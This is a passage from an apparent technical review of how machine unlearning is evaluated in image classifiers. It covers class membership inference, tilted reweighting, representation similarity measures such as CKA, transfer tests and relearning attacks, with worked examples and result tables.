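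In *One-Shot Machine Unlearning with Mnemonic Code*, Yamashita, Yamada and Shibata (2023) removed a CIFAR-10 class by perturbing the weights most sensitive to it. They then tried to separate the class's training images from its test images by their losses, and the attack scored 0.49, where 0.5 is guessing. The attack therefore found no sign that the model remembered individual images, but a model can treat training and test images of airplanes alike and still recognize airplanes.

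Yamashita and colleagues then tried a comparison better suited to classes. They trained a network without class 0, removed class 1 from it, and compared its losses on classes 0 and 1. The losses roughly overlapped but differed slightly. They also differed slightly in another network trained without either class. Two classes can therefore produce different losses even if neither was in the training data, so one unseen class is a poor reference for another.

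The same difficulty can inflate an attack's success. *Rewind-to-Delete* (2024) notes that an attack may succeed merely by recognising the class if the forget set is a single class and the comparison images come from a mixture. *Machine Unlearning in Learned Databases* (2023) warns of a similar problem with tabular data and recommends drawing the non-members from the same distribution as the forget set.

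*Unlearning via Sparse Representations* (2023) comes close to treating membership inference as irrelevant to class deletion. It argues that the traditional attack concerns the removal of a few specific examples, and that its own methods, which remove whole classes, are not designed to withstand it. This is reasonable if the owner only wants the model to stop using a label. It is much less convincing for face recognition, where a person's presence in the training data may itself be private.

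*Unlearning via Sparse Representations* tested whether an attacker could use the model's losses to tell an unlearned class from a class held out of training. The attacker was right 53.5% of the time against the paper's own method and 51.5% against SCRUB with its rewind step. But the researchers had stopped their own method when the losses on the two classes matched, so an attack that used only those losses was likely to do little better than guessing.

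### The class membership inference attack

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues compare a model that has unlearned a class with one retrained without that class, which avoids comparing one class with another. They call their test the class membership inference attack, a name *Unlearning via Sparse Representations* had already used for its loss-based test. The final version of their paper, *Unlearning Isn't Forgetting*, appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. The first version, by Wang and colleagues, called the attack MIA-NN, as does a dissertation on the same work, *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, 2025).

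The attack starts from a game that tests the membership of a whole class instead of a single example. A challenger trains one model on all classes and then unlearns one class, and trains a second model on the retain set alone. The attacker receives one of the two models, chosen by a coin toss, and the name of the unlearned class, and has to say whether that class was in the model's training data.

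To prepare, the evaluator trains reference models on the retain set, three of them in the main experiments. If automobile is the forget class, the test then goes as follows:

1. Pick a remaining class, such as truck. For each test image of the nine remaining classes, record the reference model's truck logit.
2. Train a small classifier to separate trucks from everything else using that one number.
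3. Apply the classifier to the automobile test images and record the share it accepts as trucks.
4. Repeat this for every remaining class and average over the reference models. The class with the highest share is the nearest class.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 3 with the unlearned model, for the nearest class only, and compare its share with the reference models' share.

The unlearned model has its own small classifier because logit scales can differ between networks. Suppose both classifiers accept any image with a truck logit above 4. If four automobile images have truck logits of 8, 7, 5 and 3 in the reference model, its classifier accepts 75% of them. If the same images have truck logits of 5, 1, 0 and −2 in the unlearned model, its classifier accepts 25%, a gap of 50 percentage points.

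The paper calls the share an attack accuracy, although a low share exposes an unlearned model. The target is the retrained model's share, not 100%. The share also differs from the proportion of automobiles that the model labels "truck", because the small classifier uses only the truck logit.

### What the test found on CIFAR-10

The table gives results for ResNet-18 in per cent. The first column is the share of automobiles accepted as trucks, and the second is the share of deleted-class images accepted as the nearest class, averaged over deletions of each of the ten classes. The "ordinary attack" column is the share of forget-set images that the usual attack classified as non-members. The ideal U-LiRA accuracy is 50. Tilted reweighting is the method that Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues propose.

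| Model | Automobile as truck | Nearest class, ten-class average | Ordinary attack | U-LiRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 90.10 | 95.27 | 100.00 | – |
| Fine-tuning | 76.65 | 84.78 | 96.53 | 72.57 |
| Random labelling | 35.18 | 49.21 | 94.99 | 96.79 |
| Gradient ascent | 17.14 | 28.15 | 96.70 | 84.47 |
| ℓ1-sparse | 10.95 | 14.19 | 100.00 | 98.32 |
| SalUn | 6.51 | 9.62 | 96.33 | 97.50 |
| SCRUB | 9.74 | 10.24 | 85.01 | 71.91 |
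| SVD | 52.23 | 67.19 | 97.20 | 79.30 |
| Tilted reweighting | 83.63 | 95.82 | 97.65 | 71.12 |
| Tilted reweighting, two layers | – | 94.67 | 96.35 | 67.72 |

SalUn had a forget accuracy of zero and came within four points of the retrained model on the ordinary attack, but it was almost 84 points away on the automobile test. The results on the other datasets were similar. For the digit 8, the retrained model scored 74.61, SalUn 7.39 and SCRUB 8.05. For beavers, the retrained model scored 74.87, SalUn 6.53 and SCRUB 7.54.

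The training targets plausibly explain much of this. SalUn assigns random wrong labels, so "truck" comes up about one time in nine, as often as "frog". SCRUB's objective doesn't favour similar classes either. Fine-tuning, which came closest to retraining among the older methods, does not train on the forget set, so the model's errors can still follow the resemblance between classes. Targets cannot be the whole explanation, though, because random labelling uses the same kind of wrong labels as SalUn and scored 35.18. Bad Teacher, which the study did not include, would probably score low as well, because its targets for the forget set come from an untrained network that has not learned to favour trucks.

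U-LiRA gives a different ranking. It detected SalUn 97.50% of the time, SCRUB 71.91% and tilted reweighting 71.12%, whereas SCRUB and tilted reweighting are more than 70 points apart on the class membership test. This U-LiRA experiment was small, with three unlearned and three retrained models. It also used statistics for whole classes, while the attack by Hayes and colleagues is strong because it treats each example separately. A larger experiment might separate the methods differently.

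No method came close to 50% on U-LiRA, including the new one. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues report that their method reduces the gap to retraining by 19% compared with the best earlier method, but that figure matches the two-layer variant. The best earlier method was 21.91 points from 50%, and the two-layer variant was 17.72 points away. The full version was 21.12 points away, an improvement of about 4%.

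SCRUB's low score on the class membership test also contrasts with its results on CIFAR-10 features, where it was close to the retrained model on linear probes and the Information Difference Index. Both results can hold because a network can lose much of the information that distinguished automobiles and still mislabel them differently from a retrained model. A low score is therefore evidence that the model was not simply trained without the class, which matters if the deletion is meant to be private, but it does not show that anyone could recover the class from the network.

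### Tilted reweighting

The proposed repair trains the model to make the retrained model's mistakes. Suppose the original model gives a photograph of an automobile a probability of 0.90 for automobile, 0.06 for truck and 0.04 for ship. Masking automobile, as head distillation does, rescales the other two to 0.6 and 0.4. But Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues found that the retrained model gives truck a much higher probability than rescaling does. A likely reason is that the original model's truck score on automobile photographs fell as it learned to tell the two classes apart, which the retrained model never had to do.

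Tilted reweighting therefore multiplies each rescaled probability by a factor that grows with the class's similarity to the forget class. If p̃_j is the rescaled probability of class j, s_j its similarity and β the strength of the tilt, the new target is

q_j = p̃_j e^(β s_j) / Σ_i p̃_i e^(β s_i), summed over the remaining classes.

With similarities of 0.3 for truck and 0.1 for ship, and a strength of 10, the calculation is

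truck: 0.6 × e^3 ≈ 12.05

ship: 0.4 × e^1 ≈ 1.09

so the target is 12.05 / 13.14 ≈ 0.92 for truck and 0.08 for ship. The model then trains on this target for forget-set images and on the correct labels for the retain set.

The exponential form comes from an optimisation problem. The tilt raises the average similarity from 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.22 under the rescaled target to about 0.28. Of all the distributions over the remaining classes with that higher average, the tilted one is closest to the original model's output in Kullback-Leibler divergence. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues also proved that a moderate tilt brings the target closer to the retrained model's output than plain rescaling does, provided the retrained model leans toward similar classes. The distance to the retrained output is a bowl-shaped function of β, so it is smaller than at β = 0 for any β between zero and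 the lowest point, and for values slightly past that point.

In practice, the similarities come from the angles between the classes' rows of output weights. These angles differ little, so the tilt is much gentler than in the example. For automobile, the cosines with truck, ship and airplane were 0.937, 0.922 and 0.919. With default settings, the multiplier's share for truck rose only from 0.11, an equal share among nine classes, to 0.15. The method depends on neural collapse being incomplete in the original network, because complete collapse would make every pair of classes equally similar and the tilt would have no effect.

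Results for deleting automobile with different strengths show what the tilt contributes:

| Strength β | Automobile as truck (%) | Retain accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain rescaling) | 47.2 | 94.35 |
| 5 | 76.1 | 94.37 |
| 10 | 82.1 | 94.28 |
| 15 | 87.8 | 93.78 |
| 20 | 98.6 | 77.67 |
| Retrained model | 90.1 | 94.58 |

Plain rescaling reaches only about half the retrained model's score, so the class membership test would probably detect a model trained to imitate a mask. The researchers used a strength of 10 throughout. A strength of 20 overshoots the retrained model and lowers retain accuracy by almost 17 points.

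### Where the test is weak

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues themselves call the attack heuristic. No theorem connects its score to the amount of information left in a model, and the score changes with the details of the test. The first version, by Wang and colleagues, gave the small classifier the truck probability instead of the truck logit. Converted to the same direction, its results for automobile differ considerably from the later ones:

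| Model | First version, probabilities (%) | Final version, logits (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 99.89 | 90.10 |
| Fine-tuning | 77.91 | 76.65 |
| Boundary unlearning | 80.21 | 21.53 |
| SVD | 5.60 | 52.23 |
| SalUn | 23.20 | 6.51 |

SalUn is far from the retrained model in both versions, but SVD swaps rank with boundary unlearning, which shifts the original model's decision boundaries to imitate retraining. The test is therefore more reliable for finding large failures than for ranking methods. Other settings may also have changed between the two versions.

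Averaging over classes can also hide failures, because a shortfall in one class can cancel an excess in another. Tilted reweighting scored 95.82 over the ten classes, slightly above the retrained model's 95.27, but its score for automobile was 6.47 points below the retrained model's. The standard deviation across the three retrained models was only 1.04 points for that class. An attacker who knew this spread would probably recognise the unlearned model and win the game, although three models give only a rough estimate of the spread.

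The test also uses only one neighbouring class. When frog was the forget class, the retrained model favoured several classes, and the score for the nearest one does not measure how the remaining probability is split among the others. Wang and colleagues had proposed a fuller comparison, total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two models' class probabilities. If a retrained model gave 0.92 to truck and 0.08 to ship, and an unlearned model gave 0.6 and 0.4, the distance would be 0.32.

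The test requires at least one reference model, so an owner who trains one has to spend the computation that unlearning was meant to save. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) notes that attacks designed for evaluation usually assume extensive knowledge, while a real attacker often has only the model's answers. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues tried a more realistic setting, in which they trained the original model on one part of the CIFAR-10 training set and gave the attacker the other part, enough to train one reference model. That model scored 83.1 for automobile, compared with 66.8 for fine-tuning, 9.4 for SCRUB, 2.11 for SalUn and 86.1 for tilted reweighting. So an outsider could run the test without the owner's training data, but would still need the model's scores, images of the deleted class and suitable data for the remaining classes.

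The test's most important limit is that a model can pass while its features still encode the class, because the test measures one logit and the output layer alone can produce the right value. The two-layer variant of tilted reweighting updates only two randomly selected layers, yet it scored 94.67 against 95.27 for retraining. This result alone does not prove that the class survived, since changing one early layer can alter all the features that follow.

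The earlier three-class example of cars, trucks and ships, in which each class's output weights start out equal to its mean, gives an explicit case. Leave the encoder and the ship weights unchanged, lower the car logit until it never wins, and set the truck weights to μ_truck + μ_car. The scores are then:

| Features at | Truck score | Ship score | Label given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car mean | 0.5 | −0.5 | truck |
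| Truck mean | 0.5 | −0.5 | truck |
| Ship mean | −1.0 | 1.0 | ship |

Cars and trucks get the same truck score, so a classifier that accepts the trucks must also accept the cars. The model labels every truck and ship correctly and never predicts "car". It passes the class membership test, but the car features have not changed, and a linear probe would easily separate them from the truck features.

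Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues examined features using two-dimensional maps. After full tilted reweighting, the automobile images mixed with the trucks, as they do in the retrained model, while SalUn left them in a fairly separate cluster. This suggests that training every layer on the tilted target changes the features too. Confirming this would require a test on the features themselves, such as a probe, because neither the maps nor the class membership score measures how easily someone could still separate the two classes.

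## Comparing internal representations in large image models

Most of the feature tests described so far used datasets of ten or a hundred classes. In *Are We Truly Forgetting?*, Kim, Cha and Kim (2025) used the much larger ImageNet-1K. They deleted between 100 and 300 of its 1,000 classes and compared each unlearned model's features with those of a retrained model.

### Why small datasets and random classes make unlearning look easier

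Kim and colleagues list eight earlier papers on unlearning methods. Six of them deleted a single class, and none used a dataset larger than about 110,000 images. Deleting one class in ten requires little change, because the model only has to stop predicting that class and keep classifying nine well-separated ones correctly. Deleting 100 ImageNet classes changes the right answer for roughly 128,000 training images, and the model must still classify the other 900 classes, many of them closely related. Random labelling and SalUn came close to retraining on CIFAR-10 when judged by accuracy, but fell far behind on ImageNet-1K.

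Choosing the forget classes at random makes the task easier. If a few bird species are among the deleted classes, dozens of others remain, and a network retrained on those still learns features for beaks and feathers. Its encoder ends up much like the original, so an unlearning method that doesn't change the encoder will look nearly right.

### Centred kernel alignment

Kim and colleagues compared encoders using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) introduced for neural networks. Two networks have no common set of features, so comparing feature 17 in one with feature 17 in the other is usually meaningless. CKA instead compares which images have similar representations in each network.

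Run the same n images through both networks and subtract each feature's average (the centring). For each network, multiply the feature vectors of every pair of images together to get an n × n table of similarities, K for the first network and L for the second. Then

CKA = Σ K_ij L_ij / √( Σ K_ij² · Σ L_ij² ), summed over all pairs of images i and j.

This is the cosine of the angle between the two tables, as *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) explains. It runs from 0 to 1 and does not change if one network's features are all rotated or scaled up together. (The formula that Kim and colleagues print lacks the square root and would not give 1 for identical networks. Their results do, so they presumably used the standard one.)

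For example, suppose two networks with one feature each process images of a car, a truck and a frog. The first gives them 1, 1 and −2, so it treats the car and the truck as alike. The second gives them 1, −2 and 1, so it pairs the car with the frog. The products of matching entries in the two tables add up to 9, and the squares in each table add up to 36, so CKA is 9/36 = 0.25. If the second network had given 2, 2 and −4, CKA would be 1.

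### Transfer to other datasets

The second test measures how useful the features are on other datasets. Kim and colleagues froze each encoder and applied it to Office-Home (65 kinds of everyday object), CUB (200 bird species) and DomainNet-126 (126 classes in several visual styles). They gave each test image the majority label of its five nearest neighbours among labelled images, which required no training. They also computed CKA on these datasets.

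Two scores combine the results, and both equal 1 for the retrained model. The output score is the product of four terms, one each for forget and retain classes in training and test images. Each term is 1 − gap, where the gap is the difference in accuracy from the retrained model. The representation score is (1 − gap in transfer accuracy) × CKA with the retrained model.

The table shows results for ResNet-50 after deleting 100 random classes. Transfer accuracy and CKA are percentages averaged over the three datasets. Pseudo-labelling trains the model to assign each forget-set image to the remaining class that the original model scored highest for it. DUCK moves the features of forget-set images toward the centre of the nearest wrong class.

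| Model | Forget accuracy | Retain accuracy | Output score | Transfer accuracy | CKA with retrained | Representation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.2 | 80.1 | 0.05 | 69.2 | 84.6 | 0.81 |
| Retrained | 0.0 | 76.0 | 1.00 | 65.4 | 100.0 | 1.00 |
| Fine-tuning | 9.9 | 79.5 | 0.78 | 66.3 | 82.2 | 0.81 |
| Pseudo-labelling | 1.0 | 79.5 | 0.94 | 69.2 | 86.9 | 0.84 |
| DUCK | 0.9 | 74.6 | 0.96 | 67.1 | 86.3 | 0.85 |
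| SalUn | 10.4 | 19.7 | 0.15 | 29.7 | 8.7 | 0.06 |
| SCRUB | 1.1 | 67.3 | 0.80 | 65.9 | 61.8 | 0.60 |

Kim and colleagues give no scores for the original model, but their formulas yield 0.05 and 0.81. The second is the representation score, so a model that has forgotten nothing scores level with fine-tuning and well above SCRUB on that measure. With random forget classes, a representation score of 0.84 or 0.85 is therefore weak evidence that a method has removed the classes.

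Pseudo-labelling gives accuracies close to the retrained model's, but its transfer accuracy is within 0.1 points of the original model's on all three datasets. Kim and colleagues also repeated the unlearning with only the last layer trainable, which leaves the encoder unchanged. For several methods, the full and restricted versions had very similar features and similar output scores. This matches what Gao and colleagues found on smaller datasets.

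SalUn failed differently, by severely damaging the network. Kim and colleagues treat SalUn as using only the forget set, whereas Fan and colleagues' version also uses retain images. Kim and colleagues' run took 34 minutes. Jeon and colleagues ran SalUn for much longer on ImageNet-1K and did little damage, though they deleted only five classes. Leaving out the retain images probably explains much of the damage in Kim and colleagues' run.

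SCRUB's average transfer accuracy is close to the retrained model's partly because differences in opposite directions cancel out. SCRUB was 2.6 points below the retrained model on Office-Home and 5.3 points above it on CUB, where its accuracy of 42.2% was close to the original model's 43.4%. The usual membership inference attack detected none of this. It classified 99% of forget-set images as non-members for SCRUB and 88% for SalUn, compared with 100% for the retrained model. Kim and colleagues did not test Bad Teacher.

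### Being close to the original model

Every unlearned model in the study had features more like the original model's than the retrained model's, and Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that unlearning had not erased the targeted information from the encoder. That inference is weaker than it looks because an unlearned model starts from the original model's weights, while the retrained model starts from scratch and ends up slightly different by chance. An unlearned model could therefore lose every trace of the forget classes and still resemble the original model more than the retrained one.

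The retrained model's CKA is 100 because it is compared with itself. A second retrained model would score lower, and without its score we cannot tell whether the original model's 84.6 is low.

Kim and colleagues suggest that when no retrained model is available, similarity to the original could serve as a rough measure of unlearning. This would save time, since their retraining took 4,667 minutes and the feature comparisons on CUB took 38 seconds. But a model with damaged features would also score well. SalUn and gradient ascent had very low similarity to both reference models because their features had collapsed. In another of their experiments, adding enough random noise during pseudo-labelling lowered transfer accuracy as well as similarity to both reference models.

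### Top Class-wise Forgetting

Kim and colleagues propose a better approach, Top Class-wise Forgetting, which deletes the ImageNet classes most similar to those in a transfer dataset. They average the features of each class in both datasets, then rank the ImageNet classes by cosine similarity to the transfer classes. For Office-Home, they delete the ImageNet classes that best match its 65 classes, plus the next 35. A model retrained without these classes should be noticeably worse at Office-Home.

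Retraining without 100 random classes reduced transfer accuracy on Office-Home from 80.3% to 77.3%, while retraining without the 100 most similar classes reduced it to 66.1%. On CUB, accuracy fell from 43.4% to 36.9% and 23.9%, respectively. The table gives the results for similar classes, in per cent.

| Model | Office-Home: forget accuracy | Retain accuracy | Transfer accuracy | CUB: forget accuracy | Retain accuracy | Transfer accuracy |
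|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | – | 80.3 | – | – | 43.4 |
| Retrained | 0.0 | 76.2 | 66.1 | 0.0 | 74.9 | 23.9 |
| Pseudo-labelling | 1.1 | 80.0 | 76.2 | 0.7 | 78.6 | 37.3 |
| DUCK | 1.5 | 73.9 | 73.6 | 6.8 | 74.7 | 33.6 |
| SalUn | 1.6 | 6.4 | 25.5 | 5.2 | 30.3 | 3.7 |
| SCRUB | 0.0 | 0.1 | 8.9 | 0.0 | 3.5 | 5.3 |

Retraining without the bird-like classes lowered accuracy on CUB by 19.5 points. Pseudo-labelling lowered it by only 6.1 points, so it kept about two-thirds of the advantage from training on the deleted classes, even though its forget accuracy was 0.7%. DUCK kept half of it. This is the most convincing result in the study because it shows that the models still benefit from the deleted data, and it does not depend on how similar two independently trained networks ought to be.

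Low transfer accuracy is harder to interpret. SCRUB scored 5.3% on CUB, but its network also lost nearly all its accuracy on the remaining classes. Kim and colleagues blame SCRUB's objective, which pushes the student away from the teacher on the forget set without limit. They also reused the settings they had chosen for random classes, so new settings might have prevented some of the damage. SCRUB also scaled poorly with random classes, as forget accuracy was still 55.6% after it was used to unlearn 300 of them.

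The representation score uses the absolute gap in transfer accuracy between the unlearned model and the retrained one, so it penalizes a model ten points above the retrained one as much as a model ten points below it. The first still benefits from the deleted data, while the second is damaged. The raw accuracies are more useful because they show the direction of the gap.

Kim and colleagues repeated the random-class experiment on two newer architectures, Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T, and found a broadly similar ranking. For both architectures, all models started from weights pretrained on the larger ImageNet-21K, including the retrained models used as references. The retrained models may therefore have inherited features for the deleted classes.

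### Measuring against ten retrained models

Yong and colleagues trained ten CIFAR-10 models without the forget class and measured how much they differed from one another, a comparison missing from the ImageNet study. CKA between pairs of these retrained models ranged from about 0.78 to 0.84 on forget-set images and from 0.91 to 0.94 on retain-set images. An unlearned model that matches a retrained one should therefore have a forget-set CKA of about 0.8 with it, rather than 1. Another retrained model, not among the ten, also fell within both ranges.

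They also compared the directions in which unlearning and retraining moved the features. The average feature vector of the forget set is m_o in the original model, m_u in the unlearned model and m_r in a retrained model. Directional alignment is the cosine of the angle between m_u − m_o and m_r − m_o, so it is 1 if unlearning and retraining moved the average in the same direction. They repeated the calculation for retain-set images.

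| Model | Forget accuracy (%) | Forget class, linear probe (%) | CKA, forget set | CKA, retain set | Direction, forget set | Direction, retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.65 | 98.20 | 0.580 | 0.916 | – | – |
| Retrained | 0.00 | 45.14 | 0.800 | 0.926 | 0.956 | 0.543 |
| SCRUB | 0.00 | 46.02 | 0.517 | 0.819 | 0.925 | −0.280 |
| POUR-P | 0.00 | 83.38 | 0.627 | 0.915 | 0.816 | 0.401 |

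The SCRUB model passes the linear-probe check, but by forget-set CKA it is further from the retrained models than the original model was. SCRUB also moved the average retain-set feature about 4.6 times as far as retraining did, in a roughly opposite direction. Yong and colleagues conclude that probing is useful but does not fully establish whether a model resembles a retrained one.

The warning about SCRUB's resemblance to a retrained model is fair, but a low CKA does not mean that SCRUB still retains information about the class. POUR-P, the projection method tested earlier, has a higher forget-set CKA than SCRUB, yet a probe recognises the deleted class far more often in POUR-P's features. POUR-P is therefore the greater concern for an owner who needs the class to be unreadable. Neither method is good enough if the unlearned model has to be indistinguishable from a retrained one.

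The forget-set direction is weak evidence because both movements start at the same point. Suppose the original average is (2, 0, 0), the retrained average is (0, 1, 0) and the unlearned average is (0, 0, 1). The two end points are orthogonal, but the movements, (−2, 1, 0) and (−2, 0, 1), have a cosine of 4/5 = 0.8. UNSIR still scored 0.703, although it reduced retain accuracy to 27.55%. SCRUB's negative retain-set score is more informative, though its retain accuracy of 98.98% suggests that the movement did little practical harm.

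To locate the mismatch, Yong and colleagues split every feature vector into the part along the direction from m_o to m_r (the retraining direction) and the part at right angles to it, then computed CKA for each part. A single direction might give a low score by chance, so they repeated the calculation with 100 random directions and with 45 directions that connect pairs of retrained models. In the original model and both versions of POUR, the mismatch was unusually strong along the retraining direction, while the rest of the features matched well. SCRUB's mismatch was more spread out. It was moderately concentrated along the retraining direction compared with the directions between retrained models, but not compared with the random directions.

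These results depend on the layer and the measure. In the first three of the four layers tested, even the original model had a CKA of about 0.9 with a retrained model, so the methods differed clearly only in the last layer. When Yong and colleagues replaced CKA with an older measure, SVCCA, the unlearned models scored as more similar to the retrained one. They prefer CKA because it also scores independently retrained models as similar. They did not test SalUn.

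### What a similarity score can hide

CKA averages over every pair of images, so it can barely change when a network loses one class among many. Suppose one network gives each class its own feature, and a second is identical except that it represents every car as a truck. A linear probe could identify cars perfectly in the first network but could not tell them from trucks in the second. With equal numbers of images per class, CKA between the two networks is still 0.92 for ten classes, 0.99 for a hundred and 0.999 for a thousand. A high CKA on a dataset with many classes therefore can't show whether a network has completely retained one class or completely lost it.

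Computing CKA on the forget set alone, as Yong and colleagues did, avoids the dilution but cannot show how far the forget class lies from the others. Centring subtracts the average feature of the tested images, which here is the average of the forget class. Their proof that matching outputs do not guarantee matching features takes a retrained model and adds one fixed vector, which the output layer ignores, to the features of every forget-set image. This could make the class easy to pick out, but the altered model's forget-set CKA with the retrained model would be exactly 1.

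Other problems come from how CKA is calculated. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) reports that standard CKA approaches 1 when features greatly outnumber images, even for unrelated random data. A CIFAR-100 class has 500 training images and ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, so forget-set scores in that setting may be too high unless the tester uses a corrected version. CKA can also be too low. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) shows that duplicating some features or scaling them unequally changes the score without removing any information.

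### Looking for the class itself

Two other measures focus on the forget class. Le, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *DECAF*, proposed a clustering test that needs no trained probe. An algorithm sorts CIFAR-10 features into nine groups and then into ten, without using the labels. If nine groups fit better, the deleted class has presumably dispersed among the others. If ten fit better, it probably still forms its own cluster. (This works only if the images come from all ten classes, although the paper's notation mentions only the forget set.)

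Le and colleagues judged the fit by three scores, including the silhouette. For one image, if a is the average distance to images in its own group and b is the average distance to the nearest other group, the silhouette is (b − a) / max(a, b). An image with a = 2 and b = 3 scores 0.33, and a higher average means tighter, better-separated groups. Results for four of the models were:

| Model | Forget accuracy (%) | Retain accuracy (%) | Silhouette, nine groups | Silhouette, ten groups | Verdict |
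|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.00 | 77.29 | 0.106 | 0.102 | safe |
| Fine-tuning | 30.80 | 82.48 | 0.178 | 0.179 | not safe |
| FCS | 9.00 | 84.49 | 0.218 | 0.205 | safe |
| DECAF | 0.10 | 79.42 | 0.185 | 0.183 | safe |

The margins are too small to support these verdicts, and Le and colleagues give no error bars. Fine-tuning failed because its silhouette score rose by 0.001, although its other two scores were better for nine groups, as DECAF's were. FCS, a method based on contrasting features, passed although its model still labelled 9% of the forget class correctly. A probe can also detect a class that doesn't form a cluster, because it needs only a boundary between that class and the others. The test might be useful to someone without labels, but it needs repeated runs first. Le and colleagues did not test SalUn or SCRUB.

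Hatami and colleagues kept the probe but set removal against damage. Their selectivity score for a layer is

selectivity = (AUC before − AUC after) − (retain accuracy before − retain accuracy after).

AUC is the probability that a linear probe scores a random forget-set image higher for the forget class than a random retain-set image, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Retain accuracy here is the accuracy of a probe trained to tell the remaining classes apart. Selectivity is the drop in AUC minus the drop in retain accuracy. If AUC falls from 0.99 to 0.80 and retain accuracy from 0.90 to 0.88, selectivity is 0.19 − 0.02 = 0.17, or 17 percentage points.

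Hatami and colleagues deleted the cat and dog classes from a five-layer network trained on CIFAR-10. SalUn scored 0.00% accuracy on the forget classes and 92.53% on the rest, nearly matching the retrained model's 0.00% and 92.94%. Yet they describe the selectivity of the existing methods they tested, including SalUn, as weak, near zero or negative. Their own method, DAMP, which projects forget-class directions out of the weights at every stage, came closer to the retrained model. They show the selectivity scores only in a chart, so the size of the differences is hard to judge. Their implementation of SalUn may also have affected the results. When they used it to delete one CIFAR-10 class from ResNet-18, retain accuracy was only 63.96%, compared with 93.19% in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

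A selectivity of zero is also ambiguous. A masked model scores zero because its features have not changed. A model whose AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.69 while its retain accuracy fell from 0.90 to 0.60 also scores zero, because both fell by 0.30. Reporting the two drops separately would distinguish untouched features from damaged ones.

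## Relearning the deleted class, with and without its data

Another way to check whether a class has survived unlearning is to try to bring it back. If an owner hides a class by lowering its bias in the output layer, raising the bias to its old value restores every original answer. More generally, if a very small update restores a class, unlearning probably suppressed it without removing it, because so little training should not be enough to teach a network a new class. But a small update can sometimes teach a class that the network has never seen, and a class that returns slowly may never have been removed.

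### Timing the return of the class

Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, proposed an early version of this test. They trained the unlearned network on the forgotten data again and measured its relearn time, the number of epochs until its loss fell to a fixed threshold. When they used gradient ascent to delete a CIFAR-10 class from a small convolutional network, the network misclassified all of the forget set and none of the retain set. Yet it relearned the class quickly, as did all their other baselines. Their own two methods add noise to the weights, with less noise on those that matter more for accuracy on the retain set. The resulting networks had longer relearn times, closer to that of a network that had never seen the class, but they misclassified 2% to 3% of the retain set.

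Relearn time depends on the learning rate and on how strongly the method suppressed the class. For example, two masked models may both keep the original encoder, but a shallow mask lowers the forget class's bias by 5 and a deep mask lowers it by 50. If relearning changes only that bias, each step of standard gradient descent can raise it by no more than the learning rate. At a rate of 0.1, undoing the shallow mask takes at least 50 steps and undoing the deep mask takes at least 500. The deep mask makes relearning ten times slower, although neither mask removes anything from the features.

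The anamnesis index partly corrects for the learning rate by comparing the unlearned model with a retrained one:

anamnesis index = relearning steps for the unlearned model / relearning steps for the retrained model.

The count stops when a model comes within a chosen margin of the original model's accuracy on the forget class. The target is an index near 1, and an index well below 1 suggests that the model still retained information about the class. But if the retrained model needs 100 steps, the shallow mask has an index of at least 0.5 and the deep mask at least 5. An owner could therefore reach an index of 1 by choosing the right bias.

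Which model relearns faster can also depend on the accuracy at which we stop counting steps. Suppose model A reaches 70% accuracy on the forget class after 2 steps and 90% after 40, while model B reaches 70% after 10 steps and 90% after 20. Model A is faster to 70% but slower to 90%.

*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which a network was fine-tuned to suppress some rules of an artificial grammar, then trained on the full grammar again. The longer the fine-tuning lasted, the more steps the network needed to start using the rules again. This slowdown began while a linear probe could still read the rules almost perfectly, because fine-tuning kept making them less probable and relearning had to undo that first.

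Fast relearning can also mislead. Yong and colleagues trained unlearned CIFAR-10 models on five forget-set images and counted the epochs until the models recognised 90% of the class's test images. SCRUB took four or five epochs, but by then its accuracy on the other classes was zero, so it was presumably labelling nearly every image as the forget class. POUR-D (a version of POUR) and SSD (which shrinks the weights most important to the forget set) gave better evidence of leftover information, because both reached 90% sooner than the retrained models and still recognised the other classes.

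### Rebuilding the output weights from five images

Ha, Park and Yoon (2025), in *Unlearning's Blind Spots*, found that fine-tuning on a few images usually failed to restore a deleted class in image classifiers. They then restored it without any training. Their prototypical relearning attack runs five images of the forget class through the encoder, averages the features and uses the result as the class's new output weights:

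new weights = α × (average feature / its length) + (1 − α) × old weights.

The old weights are those of the unlearned model, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of them to replace. Besides these weights, the attack changes only the class's bias. Ha and colleagues chose α so that retain accuracy fell by no more than about one point, which an owner might not notice.

In the earlier example of cars, trucks and ships, unlearning had turned the car weights into −0.9 μ_car, so a car image scored −0.9 for car and −0.35 for truck and for ship. With α = 0.6, the new weights are 0.6 μ_car − 0.4 × 0.9 μ_car = 0.24 μ_car, so the car score rises to 0.24 and the model recognises cars again. With α = 0.2, the weights are −0.52 μ_car and the attack fails, although the features are the same.

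Ha and colleagues deleted one class from CIFAR-10 and ten from CIFAR-100. The table gives the percentage accuracy on the forget set's training images after the attack. DELETE is the masking and distillation method from *Decoupled Distillation to Erase*, and Fisher forgetting is one of the two noise-based methods that Golatkar and colleagues proposed.

| Model | CIFAR-10, forget accuracy | CIFAR-10, retain accuracy | CIFAR-100, forget accuracy | CIFAR-100, retain accuracy |
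|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 58.70 | 99.86 | 44.58 | 99.78 |
| SalUn | 95.34 | 97.19 | 11.70 | 22.55 |
| DELETE | 83.84 | 99.07 | 31.72 | 93.89 |
| Fisher forgetting | 23.92 | 93.45 | 96.74 | 99.91 |

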